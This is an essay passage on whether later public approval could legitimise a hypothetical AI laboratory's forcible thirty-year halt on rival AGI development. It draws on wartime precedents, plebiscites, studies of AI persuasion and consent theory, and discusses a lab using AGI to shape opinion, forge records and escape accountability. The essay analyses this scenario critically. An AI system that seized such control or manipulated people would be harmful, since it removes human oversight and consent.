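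These votes did not mean they had changed their minds about the invasion. Any army that controls foreign territory is an occupying power under international law and has duties to the people there, whether or not its invasion was lawful. Vinuesa suggests that the Council may have cooperated only because the invasion had already happened. In September 2004, almost a year after Resolution 1511, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan still called the invasion illegal.

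### Uganda and Cambodia

Two wars ended murderous governments in 1979 but met very different reactions. Uganda's dictator, Idi Amin, invaded Tanzania in October 1978. Tanzania drove his army out, pursued it to Uganda's capital and overthrew him in April 1979. The UN Security Council did not condemn Tanzania, and Franck describes the UN's reaction as "benign silence".

Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978, after Khmer Rouge raids on its border villages, and ended a regime that had killed well over a million people. The UN General Assembly called for foreign troops to leave, and for about ten years it refused to let the government Vietnam had installed represent Cambodia. Saving lives was therefore not enough to win approval, since Vietnam's claim on that ground was at least as good as Tanzania's.

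Franck thinks the UN misjudged Vietnam's intervention in Cambodia, as juries sometimes misjudge cases, and notes that Vietnam presented little evidence of Khmer Rouge atrocities. But Vietnam was a Soviet ally, and China, the United States and most of its neighbours opposed it, while Idi Amin, whom Tanzania overthrew, had few allies left. Vietnam also kept troops in Cambodia until 1989, eight years after Tanzania's had left Uganda. A thirty-year halt to AGI development resembles Vietnam's long occupation more than Tanzania's brief one.

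### The reactor at Osirak

Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor is the closest parallel to the halt, because Israel acted alone to stop a dangerous technology. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel called the attack self-defence, saying that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear bombs. It argued that it could not wait, because bombing a working reactor could spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

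The Council rejected this claim unanimously. In Resolution 487 of June 19, it strongly condemned "the military attack by Israel in clear violation of the Charter". It also called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to international inspection and found that Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress", but Israel never paid compensation. The United States, Israel's main ally, voted in favour after its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, helped keep sanctions out of the text. Kirkpatrick said that the attack violated the Charter only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means.

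Some people changed their view of Israel's attack after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and a coalition led by the United States drove it out. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during that war, gave the former commander of Israel's air force a satellite photograph of the ruined Iraqi reactor. He wrote on it that the attack had made his job "much easier". His thanks are evidence that the United States had benefited, but he could not waive Iraq's complaint. The UN Security Council has never withdrawn its condemnation.

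It is also unclear how much the attack achieved, because nobody can observe what Iraq would have done with an intact reactor. After the 1991 war, inspectors found that Iraq had spent much of the previous decade secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb. Defenders of the attack argue that without it, Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that the reactor was poorly suited to producing material for bombs, and that Iraq was only drifting towards a weapons programme in 1981. On her account, the attack led Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, to start a secret and much larger programme. Defenders can answer that this programme had still not produced a bomb ten years later.

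The halt would not provoke a secret programme, since nobody could build an AGI, but it would be even harder to investigate. Iraq had to open its programme's sites to inspectors because it had lost a war, but the laboratory could refuse to open its records.

### Iran and Venezuela

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and on June 22 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025) claims collective self-defence and mentions American interests in "eliminating Iran's nuclear programme". In its reply, Iran called this "a gross distortion of international law" (United Nations, 2025).

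RTÉ (2025) reported that Russia, China and Pakistan had proposed a resolution condemning the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites without naming the attackers, and that the United States was likely to oppose it. The Security Council did not adopt a condemnation like the one in 1981. This time the United States was one of the attackers and could veto any resolution.

Governments outside the conflict were divided. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that Israel was doing the "dirty work" for "all of us". People who were glad that someone else had taken the risk and the blame would probably say similar things to a laboratory that had halted AGI. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) argues that the strikes were unlawful and that later events did not make them lawful.

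Just Security discusses two ideas that might replace the existing rules: the Kosovo commission's "illegal but legitimate" and a "right to self-preservation". A laboratory that feared extinction would find the second especially useful, but a government that feared the laboratory could invoke the same right to justify attacking it.

On January 3, 2026, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A Venezuelan minister quoted in Just Security's *U.S. Allies and Adversaries' Reactions to Operation Absolute Resolve to Capture Maduro* said the raid killed at least 100 people. The UN Security Council met two days later. France said the operation violated the principle of not using force, but most European and African members avoided saying directly that the United States had broken the law.

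A month later, nobody had proposed a resolution in the Council or raised the matter in the General Assembly. Security Council Report's *February 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) offers several explanations for this inaction other than approval. Some European governments feared losing American support for Ukraine, Colombia was repairing its relations with Washington, and Venezuela itself had reason to be cautious.

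The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026. According to the United Nations, the American delegate told an emergency meeting of the Security Council that the aim was to ensure Iran could never "threaten the world with a nuclear weapon". Iran struck back at American bases in the Gulf and at neighbouring countries. *Resolution 2817* (2026), adopted on March 11 by 13 votes to none, condemned Iran's attacks on seven neighbours but did not mention the American and Israeli strikes. AFP (2026) reported that China and Russia had abstained in anger at this omission. A Russian draft calling for an immediate halt to the fighting received only four votes the same day, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN Security Council fails to pass Russian resolution on Middle East* (2026).

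Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026) argues that the Council could not coherently judge Iran's response apart from the strikes that provoked it. The vote helped the attackers politically, but it did not amount to approval of the strikes. A court can likewise convict a burglary victim who shoots at the burglar's neighbours without approving of the burglary.

### Who gets endorsed

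Franck predicts that the UN will tolerate unauthorized force if there is credible evidence of an imminent and decisive attack, of serious indirect aggression such as support for terrorists, or of a humanitarian catastrophe. Evidence probably matters, but the cases are few, and politics explains several of them better. Other governments tended to tolerate an intervention when the target had few powerful friends, when a recognized government had invited the intervener, when the intervener soon left or handed control to the UN, or when they depended on the intervener.

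Another reason, which Skordas (2015) suggests in *Hegemonic Intervention as Legitimate Use of Force*, is that once a dominant power has intervened, other states have "limited choice but to confer legitimacy", because its failure would destabilize the world even more. This fits the 2003 votes on Iraq but makes them weaker evidence of agreement, since governments that endorse a war for fear of something worse may still believe that nobody should have started it.

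Intervening states and their allies can block condemnation by the Security Council if they have a veto. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, can still condemn an intervention, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding.

| Intervention | Critical draft in the Security Council | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam in Cambodia, 1978–79 | 13 for, 2 against; the Soviet Union vetoed it | Called for withdrawal, 91 to 21 |
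| Israel at Osirak, 1981 | Adopted, 15 to 0 | Condemned the attack, 109 to 2 |
| United States and Caribbean allies in Grenada, 1983 | 11 for, 1 against; the United States vetoed it | Deplored the invasion, 108 to 9 |
| United States in Panama, 1989 | 10 for, 4 against; the United States, Britain and France vetoed it | Deplored the invasion, 75 to 20 |
| NATO in Kosovo, 1999 | 3 for, 12 against | No condemnation |
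| United States in Venezuela, 2026 | None in the first month | None in the first month |

The veto is a good reason not to treat the Council's silence as approval, though it is not the only thing that protects intervening states from condemnation. The draft on Kosovo would have failed without a veto because only three members supported it, and after the raid on Venezuela nobody forced the United States to use its veto. Some scholars would let regional organizations act when the Council does nothing, arguing that the Council could always order them to stop. De Wet objects that a permanent member who quietly favoured the operation could veto that order.

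The same could happen after the halt. If the laboratory were in the United States or China, its government could veto a resolution condemning the halt. If silence then counted as approval, one friendly government could approve it on behalf of the whole world.

As in agency law, a government that approves an act afterwards can become liable for it. In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1980 that Iran's government had turned the occupation into an act of the state by approving it and keeping it going. The approval made Iran liable for reparations without making the occupation lawful.

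## Approval produced by the winner

A government that endorses a war afterwards can usually learn what happened from its own diplomats, spies and newspapers. Most people living under the halt would know only what others told them, and the laboratory would hold both the evidence and the only AGI. If people came to approve of the halt, the laboratory might have caused their approval.

### Williams's principle

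The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that such approval does not count. Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, calls this the critical theory principle, after the Frankfurt School of social critics. It disregards people's acceptance of a justification if that acceptance is "produced by the coercive power which is supposedly being justified". He states the principle in a single sentence, but the argument around it runs roughly as follows:

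1. Power does not justify its own use.
2. Someone who coerces others and claims that they would be wrong to resist owes them a justification.
3. Coercive power can drill people into accepting it.
4. When it does, their acceptance is just another effect of that power.
5. Their acceptance therefore cannot supply the justification, because the power could not supply it either.

The second premise does not cover attackers who claim no authority. Spartan officials at one time declared war every year on the helots, the people Sparta had enslaved, and Williams treats this as open warfare. The laboratory would be in a similar position if it simply stopped its rivals by force. But once it tells them that they would be wrong to undo the halt, it owes them a reason, and that reason cannot be public support that the laboratory itself produced.

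The principle does not show that the halt was wrong. If a rival's AGI would have killed everyone, that was a reason to stop it, even if the laboratory later brainwashed every survivor.

One objection is that every government shapes opinion. Democracies teach children that democracy is good, in schools funded by taxes collected by force. If that disqualified the children's later acceptance of democracy, nobody's acceptance of any government would count. Williams thought the principle was sound but acknowledged that it was hard to decide what power has "produced" in the relevant sense. He also thought that everyone's political convictions come largely from earlier historical conditions, and that this is no reason to abandon them.

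In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. Someone who learned at school that elections are a good way to remove bad rulers can find out who wrote the curriculum and still think the argument is right. But a teacher who admired the laboratory only because it had quietly deleted every critical article about the halt would probably change her mind if she found out.

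Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle is really a test of beliefs, which conflicts with Williams's aim of drawing political standards from political practice. That may be a problem for Williams's wider theory, but people can apply the test to the halt without accepting the rest.

A bigger problem is that the test depends on what people would think if they knew more, so the laboratory could answer it in its own favour, as it could with hypothetical consent. A safer test is whether people can actually find out more. Williams thought that liberals value free speech in the first instance because citizens need to know whether the state's power is justified. A government that praises itself in schools but leaves its critics and archives alone lets people test their beliefs.

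### Three votes held too late

Rulers who seize power often hold a plebiscite, a vote in which people are supposed to approve what has already happened. The word has such a bad name in France that the best way to discredit a referendum is still to call it a disguised plebiscite, according to *L'adhésion plébiscitaire* (Bluche, 2024).

Napoleon Bonaparte took power in a coup in November 1799. His new constitution took effect on December 25, before most of the country had voted on it. Men voted by signing their names for or against it in public registers. In February 1800 the government announced 3,011,007 votes in favour and 1,562 against. In 1972 the historian Claude Langlois compared this total with the returns in the archives and found only about 1.5 million genuine votes in favour. The interior ministry, under Napoleon's brother Lucien, had added roughly 900,000 votes to the local results.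 It had also counted about 500,000 votes in favour from the armed forces without asking most of the soldiers.

Langlois found that the ministry had mainly inflated the turnout, rather than concealed a majority against Napoleon. Without the fake votes, fewer people would have approved this constitution than the one of 1793, which had received about 1.8 million votes.

Napoleon's nephew, President Louis-Napoléon, dissolved France's assembly on December 2, 1851, because the constitution did not let him run again. Soldiers killed a few hundred people in Paris, and the authorities arrested about 27,000 across the country. On December 20 and 21, about 7.4 million men voted to approve his authority and about 640,000 voted against. He had planned to use public registers again, but after protests he let civilians vote by secret ballot. But a nineteenth-century history reprinted in 1851.fr's *Le 2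 décembre* (2017) notes that people had no way to inform themselves, because he had suppressed the newspapers.

Much of Louis-Napoleon's support was probably real. He had won about three-quarters of the vote in a contested presidential election in 1848, and his coup restored the vote to about three million men. In the plebiscite after the coup, about 133,000 people in Paris, where opposition was strongest, voted for him and 80,000 against. But nobody could tell from the national total how many of his supporters would have stayed with him after an open debate.

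Austria's vote in 1938 was far less free. On March 9 its chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, called a March 13 vote on independence. Hitler forced him to cancel it and resign, and German troops entered the country on March 12. The Nazis annexed Austria and then held their own vote on April 10. The ballot paper had a large circle for yes and a small one for no. Many people marked it in front of officials because using the booth looked suspicious. The Nazis had arrested tens of thousands of opponents and barred about 8 percent of the electorate, including all Jews, from voting. They announced that 99.73 percent had voted yes.

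Schuschnigg's vote would not have been fair either. He gave four days' notice and set the voting age at 24, which excluded many young Nazis. Since neither side offered Austrians a fair vote, historians still disagree about how many of them wanted the annexation.

In all three cases the ruler already held power, and a majority against him would probably not have removed him. Such a majority may also do little to keep a ruler in power later. In May 1870 about 7.4 million men again voted for Louis-Napoléon, this time to approve his reforms. In September, after the Prussians had captured him, a crowd in Paris proclaimed a republic and hardly anyone defended his throne.

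### How much approval proves

How much an approving vote proves depends, as with one person's gladness, on how often a bad act would win it too. Let p be the chance, before anyone votes, that the act was good. Let a be the chance that people approve if it was good, and b the chance that they approve if it was bad. Once they have approved, the chance that the act was good is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

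Suppose p, the chance beforehand that the act is good, is 50 percent. If people approve 95 percent of the time after a good act and 85 percent of the time after a bad one, their approval raises the chance that the act was good only to 53 percent. If they approve only 20 percent of the time after a bad act, their approval raises it to 83 percent.

| Approval after a good act | Approval after a bad act | Chance the act was good if people approve | Chance the act was good if they don't |
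|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |

In the second row, disapproval is much more informative than approval. If the laboratory had great influence over opinion and most people still condemned the halt, that would be a strong sign that something was wrong with the halt.

East Germany shows how likely approval can be after a bad act. In May 1989 its communist government announced that 98.85 percent of voters had supported the official candidates in local elections. Ten months later, in the country's first free national election, the ruling party's successor won about 16 percent. The May 1989 result would have been much the same whatever East Germans thought of their government.

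People's approval could prove little even if a laboratory behaved honestly after the halt, publishing everything it knew and never trying to influence anyone. Outsiders could not see this restraint directly, and they would know that a laboratory with something to hide would claim to be just as honest. To make approval more convincing, the laboratory would have to give up control of its records and its AGI, so that it could not have misled people.

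### Learning to like what cannot be changed

People may come to approve of the halt even if nobody tries to persuade them. Their approval could be an adaptive preference, like the one the old circus clown may have had. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. Elster's definition of adaptive preferences excludes changes that people make knowingly. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, does not have an adaptive preference, and neither does someone who tries city life and finds that she prefers the country.

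Elster thought one can rule out such adaptation if the person is free to have the thing and still doesn't want it. Nobody could make this check during the halt. After ten years, the woman of forty might say that a very long life no longer appeals to her. She might have come to this view by thinking hard about it, or she might have stopped wanting something she could not have, and she might not know which.

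It is less clear whether Williams's principle excludes her approval, because the laboratory never tried to change her mind. But the laboratory used force to remove the option, and losing it changed what she wanted. Her approval therefore seems to be a product of the laboratory's power, even if an unintended one.

Psychologists have measured this tendency on a small scale. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) surveyed 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university in California in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each person read one of several supposed expert forecasts, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush, and then rated from 1 to 9 how desirable each man's presidency would be.

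Republicans liked Bush more, and Gore less, when the forecast favoured Bush. Democrats liked Gore less when he seemed likely to lose and liked Bush slightly more, though the increase for Bush could easily be chance. The forecast did not affect the ratings of people who supported neither party. By a rough calculation from the reported statistics, party loyalty accounts for nearly 40 percent of the variation in ratings and the forecast for about 3 percent.

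The forecast might have influenced people by telling them what other voters wanted. To rule this out, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of a change in tuition fees. Students rated a large increase as less undesirable when it seemed more likely, and a large cut as less desirable when it seemed less likely. The likelihood of a small change had no such effect, which suggests that people rationalize mainly what matters to them, and the halt would matter a great deal to most people.

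Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, tested what happens when an expected change becomes real. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the details of her three field studies:

| Change | People surveyed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles, 2014 | 29 residents the day before, 50 others the following week | The second group was more positive about the ban |
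| Ontario's ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, 2015 | 127 smokers two days before, 121 others two days after | The second group played down how much they had smoked in those places |
| Donald Trump's inauguration, 2017 | 621 Americans, three times each | Afterwards, nearly twice as many had become more positive about him as had become more negative |

The first study was tiny, and the people who answered before the ban may have held different views from those who answered after it. The third study is stronger because Laurin followed the same people and registered her plan in advance. The shift appeared even among people who said they had learned nothing new about Trump. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, it also appeared among those who had preferred another candidate.

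But the result shows how many people's views shifted, not by how much, and it covers only the first three days. Trump's approval rating in Gallup's polls never reached 50 percent during that term. Laurin herself notes in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* that people often still intensely dislike the status quo.

How final a change seems may affect whether people adapt to it or resist it. In one experiment in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012), people read about a plan to lower speed limits in cities. Those who believed the change was certain viewed it more favourably than a comparison group did, while those who believed it might still fail viewed it less favourably. If this holds for larger matters, an irreversible halt would win more approval than a reversible one, for reasons unrelated to its merits.

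This research has a mixed record. FORRT's *Victim Derogation and Victim Enhancement as Alternate Routes to System Justification*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that a preregistered attempt in Japan in 2026 failed to reproduce a related finding published by Kay and Jost in 2005. That finding was about how people judge victims when they feel that their society is under threat, so the failure does not directly contradict the studies of elections and bans, but it is a reason for caution about the broader theory that people are motivated to defend the system they live in. No experiment has followed people for close to thirty years, and the effects measured so far are too small to make a hated halt popular by themselves.

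### Persuasion by AI

The laboratory could also argue its case to billions of people individually. In a study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The most effective standard model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved people's agreement about 12 points on a 100-point scale relative to a control group. A month after one of the experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained.

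The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling the models to use facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to people's values, and tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. People ought to change their minds when they learn relevant facts, but the techniques that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

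In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with people, including 56 elite debaters who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by about 8 points and the AI by about 13. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the various groups of humans. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 50 words and delayed each one by about a minute and a half, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Its advantage therefore seems to have come from how much it could say.

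Election experiments give a better idea of how such persuasion works when people already have firm opinions. In December 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* on experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the United States, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and an AI arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Opposing voters in Canada and Poland shifted by about 10 points.

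These experiments probably overstate what AI can do outside them. Researchers paid people to take part, whereas in ordinary life people can close the chat window. Nobody argued against the AI in the same conversation. A shift of a few points on a scale may not change how someone votes, and where researchers checked after a month, most of the effect had faded.

The halt would remove some of these limits. Hardly anyone would know much about the rival's AGI beforehand, and in the 2026 study the AI's advantage over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue. The laboratory could repeat its arguments for thirty years. Its critics could use the AI systems that still run, but nobody else could build an AGI to counter the laboratory's. In an election, by contrast, both parties can usually buy access to the same models.

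The halt would help to produce its own approval if people approved because of the laboratory's advantage as a persuader. The laboratory would keep that advantage only because it had forcibly stopped everyone else from building an AGI. A defender might say that Williams's principle does not apply, because persuasion is not coercion. The laboratory would indeed force nobody to listen, but its advantage as a persuader would still depend on force.

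### A catastrophe that never happens

People can often judge an emergency measure by comparing places that took it with places that did not. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars checking and fixing software that might misread the new date. Very little went wrong on January 1. Programmers cited the faults they had corrected, while sceptics cited countries that had prepared much less and also had few serious failures. People still argue about how much of the spending was necessary, but both sides have evidence that did not come from the people who authorized the spending.

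The halt would apply everywhere, so people could not compare their country with one where it didn't apply. Even without manipulation, this would make them almost as likely to approve afterwards of a bad act as of a good one. The laboratory could reduce the difference further, because it would decide whether the rival's system survived and which test results to publish. Its AGI might also be able to forge convincing messages and records.

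Some people would infer the missing evidence from the action itself. After the invasion of Iraq, sociologists interviewed American voters who wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had been involved in the attacks of September 11, 2001. Some of them had reasoned that there must have been a link because the United States had gone to war. A shopkeeper who knows nothing about the rival could similarly conclude that nobody would halt AGI for thirty years without a very good reason.

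The laboratory could reduce these doubts a little by publishing a digital fingerprint of its test results before acting. A fingerprint is a short code that reveals nothing about a file but no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Investigators could later use it to confirm that the laboratory had not rewritten the results after the halt. They could not use it to tell whether the tests had been honest or whether the laboratory had left out others that showed the rival's AGI to be safe. Testimony from the rival's engineers would be more useful, since they had reason to believe in their system, but only if they could speak without fear of the laboratory.

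### Winners whom people could judge

People can sometimes judge a winner fairly. After the Second World War the Allies occupied Germany, decided who could publish newspapers, and approved a constitution for West Germany in 1949 that its people never voted on directly. In 1951 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organization, asked West Germans when in the twentieth century their country had been best off. 2 percent named the present, and 42 percent named the Nazi years before the war. By 1963, 62 percent named the present.

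Prosperity explains part of this change, and the Allies had also tried to re-educate Germans. But newspapers had not needed an Allied licence since 1949, and West Germany had largely governed itself since 1955. Its people could vote for parties that had opposed the government's alliance with the West, although the constitutional court had banned a neo-Nazi party and the communists. Many Germans came to value the democracy the Allies had helped set up but still condemned the bombing of German cities. This selective approval is hard to explain by indoctrination, because an indoctrinated public would probably have excused the bombing too.

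Stockholm is a smaller but cleaner case. In January 2006 the city began a trial that charged drivers to enter its centre, although most residents had opposed the idea. The trial ended in July, and in September about 53 percent of voters chose to bring the charge back. By then they had seen traffic fall by about a fifth and could compare the streets with and without the charge. They could also have rejected it, as most of the neighbouring towns that held their own votes did.

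Even Napoleon's plebiscite received an independent audit, but it came more than 170 years later, too late for anyone who had voted. Langlois could correct the total because the returns had survived in public archives and no Bonaparte was left in power to punish him.

After the halt, the laboratory could hand its records and whatever remained of the rival's system to investigators it had not chosen, and give up its AGI so that it could neither reward nor threaten them. The investigators still could not observe what would have happened if nobody had stopped the rival. They would have to judge how strong the evidence of danger was when the laboratory acted, and whether the halt went further than that evidence required. If they concluded that the laboratory was right to stop the rival but wrong to impose a thirty-year halt on everyone, their approval of stopping the rival would be more convincing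 than a 99 percent vote in favour of everything the laboratory did.

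## Irreversibility and the power to refuse

Independent investigators might one day give people an honest account of the halt, but by then nobody could prevent it. If people cannot agree to what they cannot refuse, their approval would not be consent. Whether this argument succeeds depends on exactly what people can no longer change.

### Kinds of irreversible loss

The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. Some losses are irreversible in a stronger sense. Nobody can restore a manuscript after its only copy burns. A government could drain a reservoir to recover the valley underneath, but only at enormous cost. A city can recover from a power cut when the electricity returns, but nobody can revive a patient who died because a ventilator stopped.

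In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, Verbruggen (2013) treats reversibility as a matter of degree. It depends on how long the effects last, how much it would cost to revoke the decision, and how well something else could replace what people lost. By these measures, the halt is much more reversible for some people than for others.

| What the halt takes away | How long the loss lasts | Can anyone reverse it? | Substitute |
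|---|---|---|---|
| A rival company's investment | Until someone repays it | Yes, at a high cost | Money |
| New AGI | Thirty years | Not during that time | Existing AI systems, in part |
| The woman of forty's best hope of a cure | Perhaps the rest of her life | No, if she dies before the halt ends | Other treatments, if there are any |
| The lives of people who die in the disruption | For ever | No | None |

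*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) also counts a loss as irreparable if the available remedy is not enough, or perhaps if outsiders can never know whether it is enough. The woman of forty has the second problem, because nobody can tell whether an AGI would have found her a cure, and so nobody can say how much money would make up for losing the chance.

### A refusal that comes too late

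The argument against later consent to irreversible acts has three steps:

1. Consent matters because the person could have refused, and refusing would have made a difference.
2. After an irreversible act, refusing makes no difference.
3. Therefore approval given after an irreversible act is not consent.

The argument fits some cases well. If a neighbour cuts down your old oak while you are away and then asks whether you mind, your answer cannot be permission, because the neighbour has already done it.

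The first premise is too strong if "a difference" means stopping the act. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation, not knowing that the surgeon would have operated even if she had refused. Her consent seems valid. Refusing would still have made a moral difference, because the operation would then have been an assault. But if she had known that he would go ahead anyway, her yes might have expressed only resignation. People living under the halt would all know that it was going to continue, so their consent might express only resignation too.

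The second premise is false in many cases. You can sue the neighbour for the oak or report him to the police, so it still matters whether you object. People could similarly demand compensation for the halt, prosecute the laboratory's leaders or remove them from control of the AGI. On Chwang's view, consenting just means deciding not to press charges or demand compensation, so people could still refuse consent by doing either.

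Whether people approve or refuse after an irreversible act, their answer would affect only what happens next, as with a cancelled debt. The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that later approval can settle what the actor owes but cannot be what made the act permissible. Even this limited power to refuse depends on the laboratory's leaders, who would face a court only if they chose to.

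### Agreeing to continue

In the halt example, nobody can end the halt early. If it instead lasted only as long as the laboratory maintained it, the laboratory could end it on any day, and people could ask it to. They could then consent to the halt's continuation, though not to its start.

Emergency trials already rely on this distinction. Woolfall, Frith and colleagues (2015), in *Fifteen-minute consultation*, call the usual term "deferred consent" a misnomer, because parents' later consent does not cover the treatment their child has already received.

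Many parents whose children had been in the British catheter trial told the researchers that they were briefly shocked to learn of it. Their worries faded once staff explained why nobody had asked first, and they felt that their decisions had been voluntary. So people can apparently make a real choice about whether to continue something they didn't choose to start. But most parents said they would be concerned if doctors used this method to test new drugs or other significant changes in treatment, and a worldwide halt is a much bigger change than a different catheter.

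A vote to continue the halt would also be weak evidence of whether people approved of its start. After five years, a teacher who had opposed the halt might vote to keep it because she feared that ending it suddenly would set off a more reckless race. The vote would not let her decide whether to start the halt, because the laboratory had already made that choice without her.

The default matters too. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), Jefferson argued that no generation may bind the next. He calculated from mortality tables that half of all living adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, and concluded that every law should expire after 19 years. Because people live longer now, the same reasoning would give a limit of a little over thirty years, by a rough calculation. A thirty-year halt would just fit within that limit if a majority of living adults had imposed it on themselves,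 but in the halt example a private company imposes it.

Jefferson denied that the power to repeal an old law is as good as an expiry date. He argued that representation is unequal, factions capture public councils, and bribery corrupts them, so a bad law can survive even if most people oppose it. On this reasoning, a halt that ended unless people renewed it would be better evidence of agreement than one that continued until they managed to stop it.

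Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790) that expiry dates would cause violent struggles over property and discourage steady work. He thought it safer to infer that people tacitly assent to existing laws unless they positively dissent. He also thought some acts, such as borrowing money to repel a conquest, should bind later generations because those generations benefit too. The laboratory could defend its halt the same way.

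Madison's worry about expiry is a serious objection to putting a time limit on the halt. Companies might prepare to race as soon as it lapsed, and it could lapse merely because countries failed to agree on new terms. Holding the vote a year or two before the halt expires would give countries time to agree. Madison's alternative, inferring assent from silence, works only if people can repeal the halt, and in the original example they can't.

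### Consent that nobody may withdraw

Perhaps people could agree once to the full thirty years and give up the right to change their minds. Sun argues that such consent is invalid when it concerns someone's body. Her main example is a real woman, Jessica, who planned to swing into a canyon on a rope and told her boyfriend to push her if she could not jump. At the edge later that day, she begged him not to, but he pushed her anyway, and afterwards she was glad. Sun thinks he seriously wronged her because she had withdrawn her consent.

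Her first argument is that irrevocable consent cannot be sufficiently informed. Jessica could learn everything about canyon swinging and still not know how she would feel at the edge. Someone who tries on a dress knows whether she wants to wear it today, but cannot safely promise to wear it unaltered in a year, when she may be pregnant or dislike the style. Consent based on what she knows now is valid until she withdraws it, but she doesn't know enough to make it permanent.

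Her second argument concerns bodily integrity. Sun describes the body as the point where a person's subjective experience meets the rest of the world. Someone too frightened to think clearly still experiences a threat to her body, so she must be able to protect herself by saying no. Her calmer earlier self has no authority to take that power away. Sun accepts that others may sometimes override such a refusal, for instance by committing a suicidal relative to hospital. But she thinks the family still infringes something important, and that it is appropriate for them to feel guilty.

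Sun does not extend her conclusion to property, because people can give things away irrevocably. If you give a friend a book, you cannot demand it back next year just because your tastes have changed. The halt mostly restricts what people may build and buy, so the argument from bodily integrity applies directly only to people whom the disruption injures or kills. It does not apply directly to the woman of forty, because she loses a possible treatment without anyone touching her body.

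The argument from information might apply more widely, since nobody knows what they will want in twenty years. But that uncertainty alone can't invalidate a permanent commitment, or nobody could validly sell a house. Sun thinks people need more information when the stakes are higher, and a worldwide halt has far higher stakes than a house sale. That is a good reason to include a way out in any agreement to a thirty-year halt, though it doesn't prove that an agreement without one would be invalid.

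Consent can also be revocable when the act is irreversible. Jessica could change her mind until her boyfriend pushed her, but not while she was falling. Sun's view therefore allows people to consent to an irreversible act, provided they can withdraw until it happens, but the laboratory's secrecy prevents them from withdrawing.

### Protecting the future without deciding it

Someone who acts without consent can at least try to leave other people as much to decide as possible. Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, agrees that no small group should directly decide how the future goes, but he thinks AGI will probably destroy the world if nobody acts. He therefore proposes that whoever acts should end the immediate danger before making any lasting decisions, then hand the question of how to shape the future to "some healthy process" that leaves room for moral progress.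 To show why moral progress matters, he asks readers to imagine that the Romans had permanently fixed their morals two thousand years ago.

This is better than the actor keeping power. Like Jefferson's ward, who could disavow his guardian's purchase, people could reject much of what the actor wanted, but they could not undo the deaths or recover the years they had lost.

The laboratory would still choose the process. A vote in which every person counted equally would favour populous countries, and one vote per country would favour small ones. A council of philosophers would favour whatever its selectors considered good philosophy. Soares thinks it should not matter who does the job if they do it properly, because a good process would reach much the same result from different starting points. That may be true for slavery or torture, but it is much less obvious for questions such as how many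 people there should be. Nobody could check Soares's claim before the laboratory chose a process.

The laboratory would also choose the date. Soares would prefer a short period of reflection to a long one if the short one is enough, but somebody has to judge whether it is. Rulers who take power in an emergency often find reasons to delay. Zia-ul-Haq promised Pakistan elections within ninety days of his coup in 1977, and he was still president when he died eleven years later.

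Soares expects people capable of ending the danger to be unusually willing to give up power. He says that, as far as he knows, all serious alignment researchers are looking for ways to avoid imposing their own values on the future. But they do not yet have the power to impose anything, so this is weak evidence of what they would do with it. Critch expects rivals to be afraid of a planned pivotal act, and if they were, they would have little reason to rely on a promise to hand over control.

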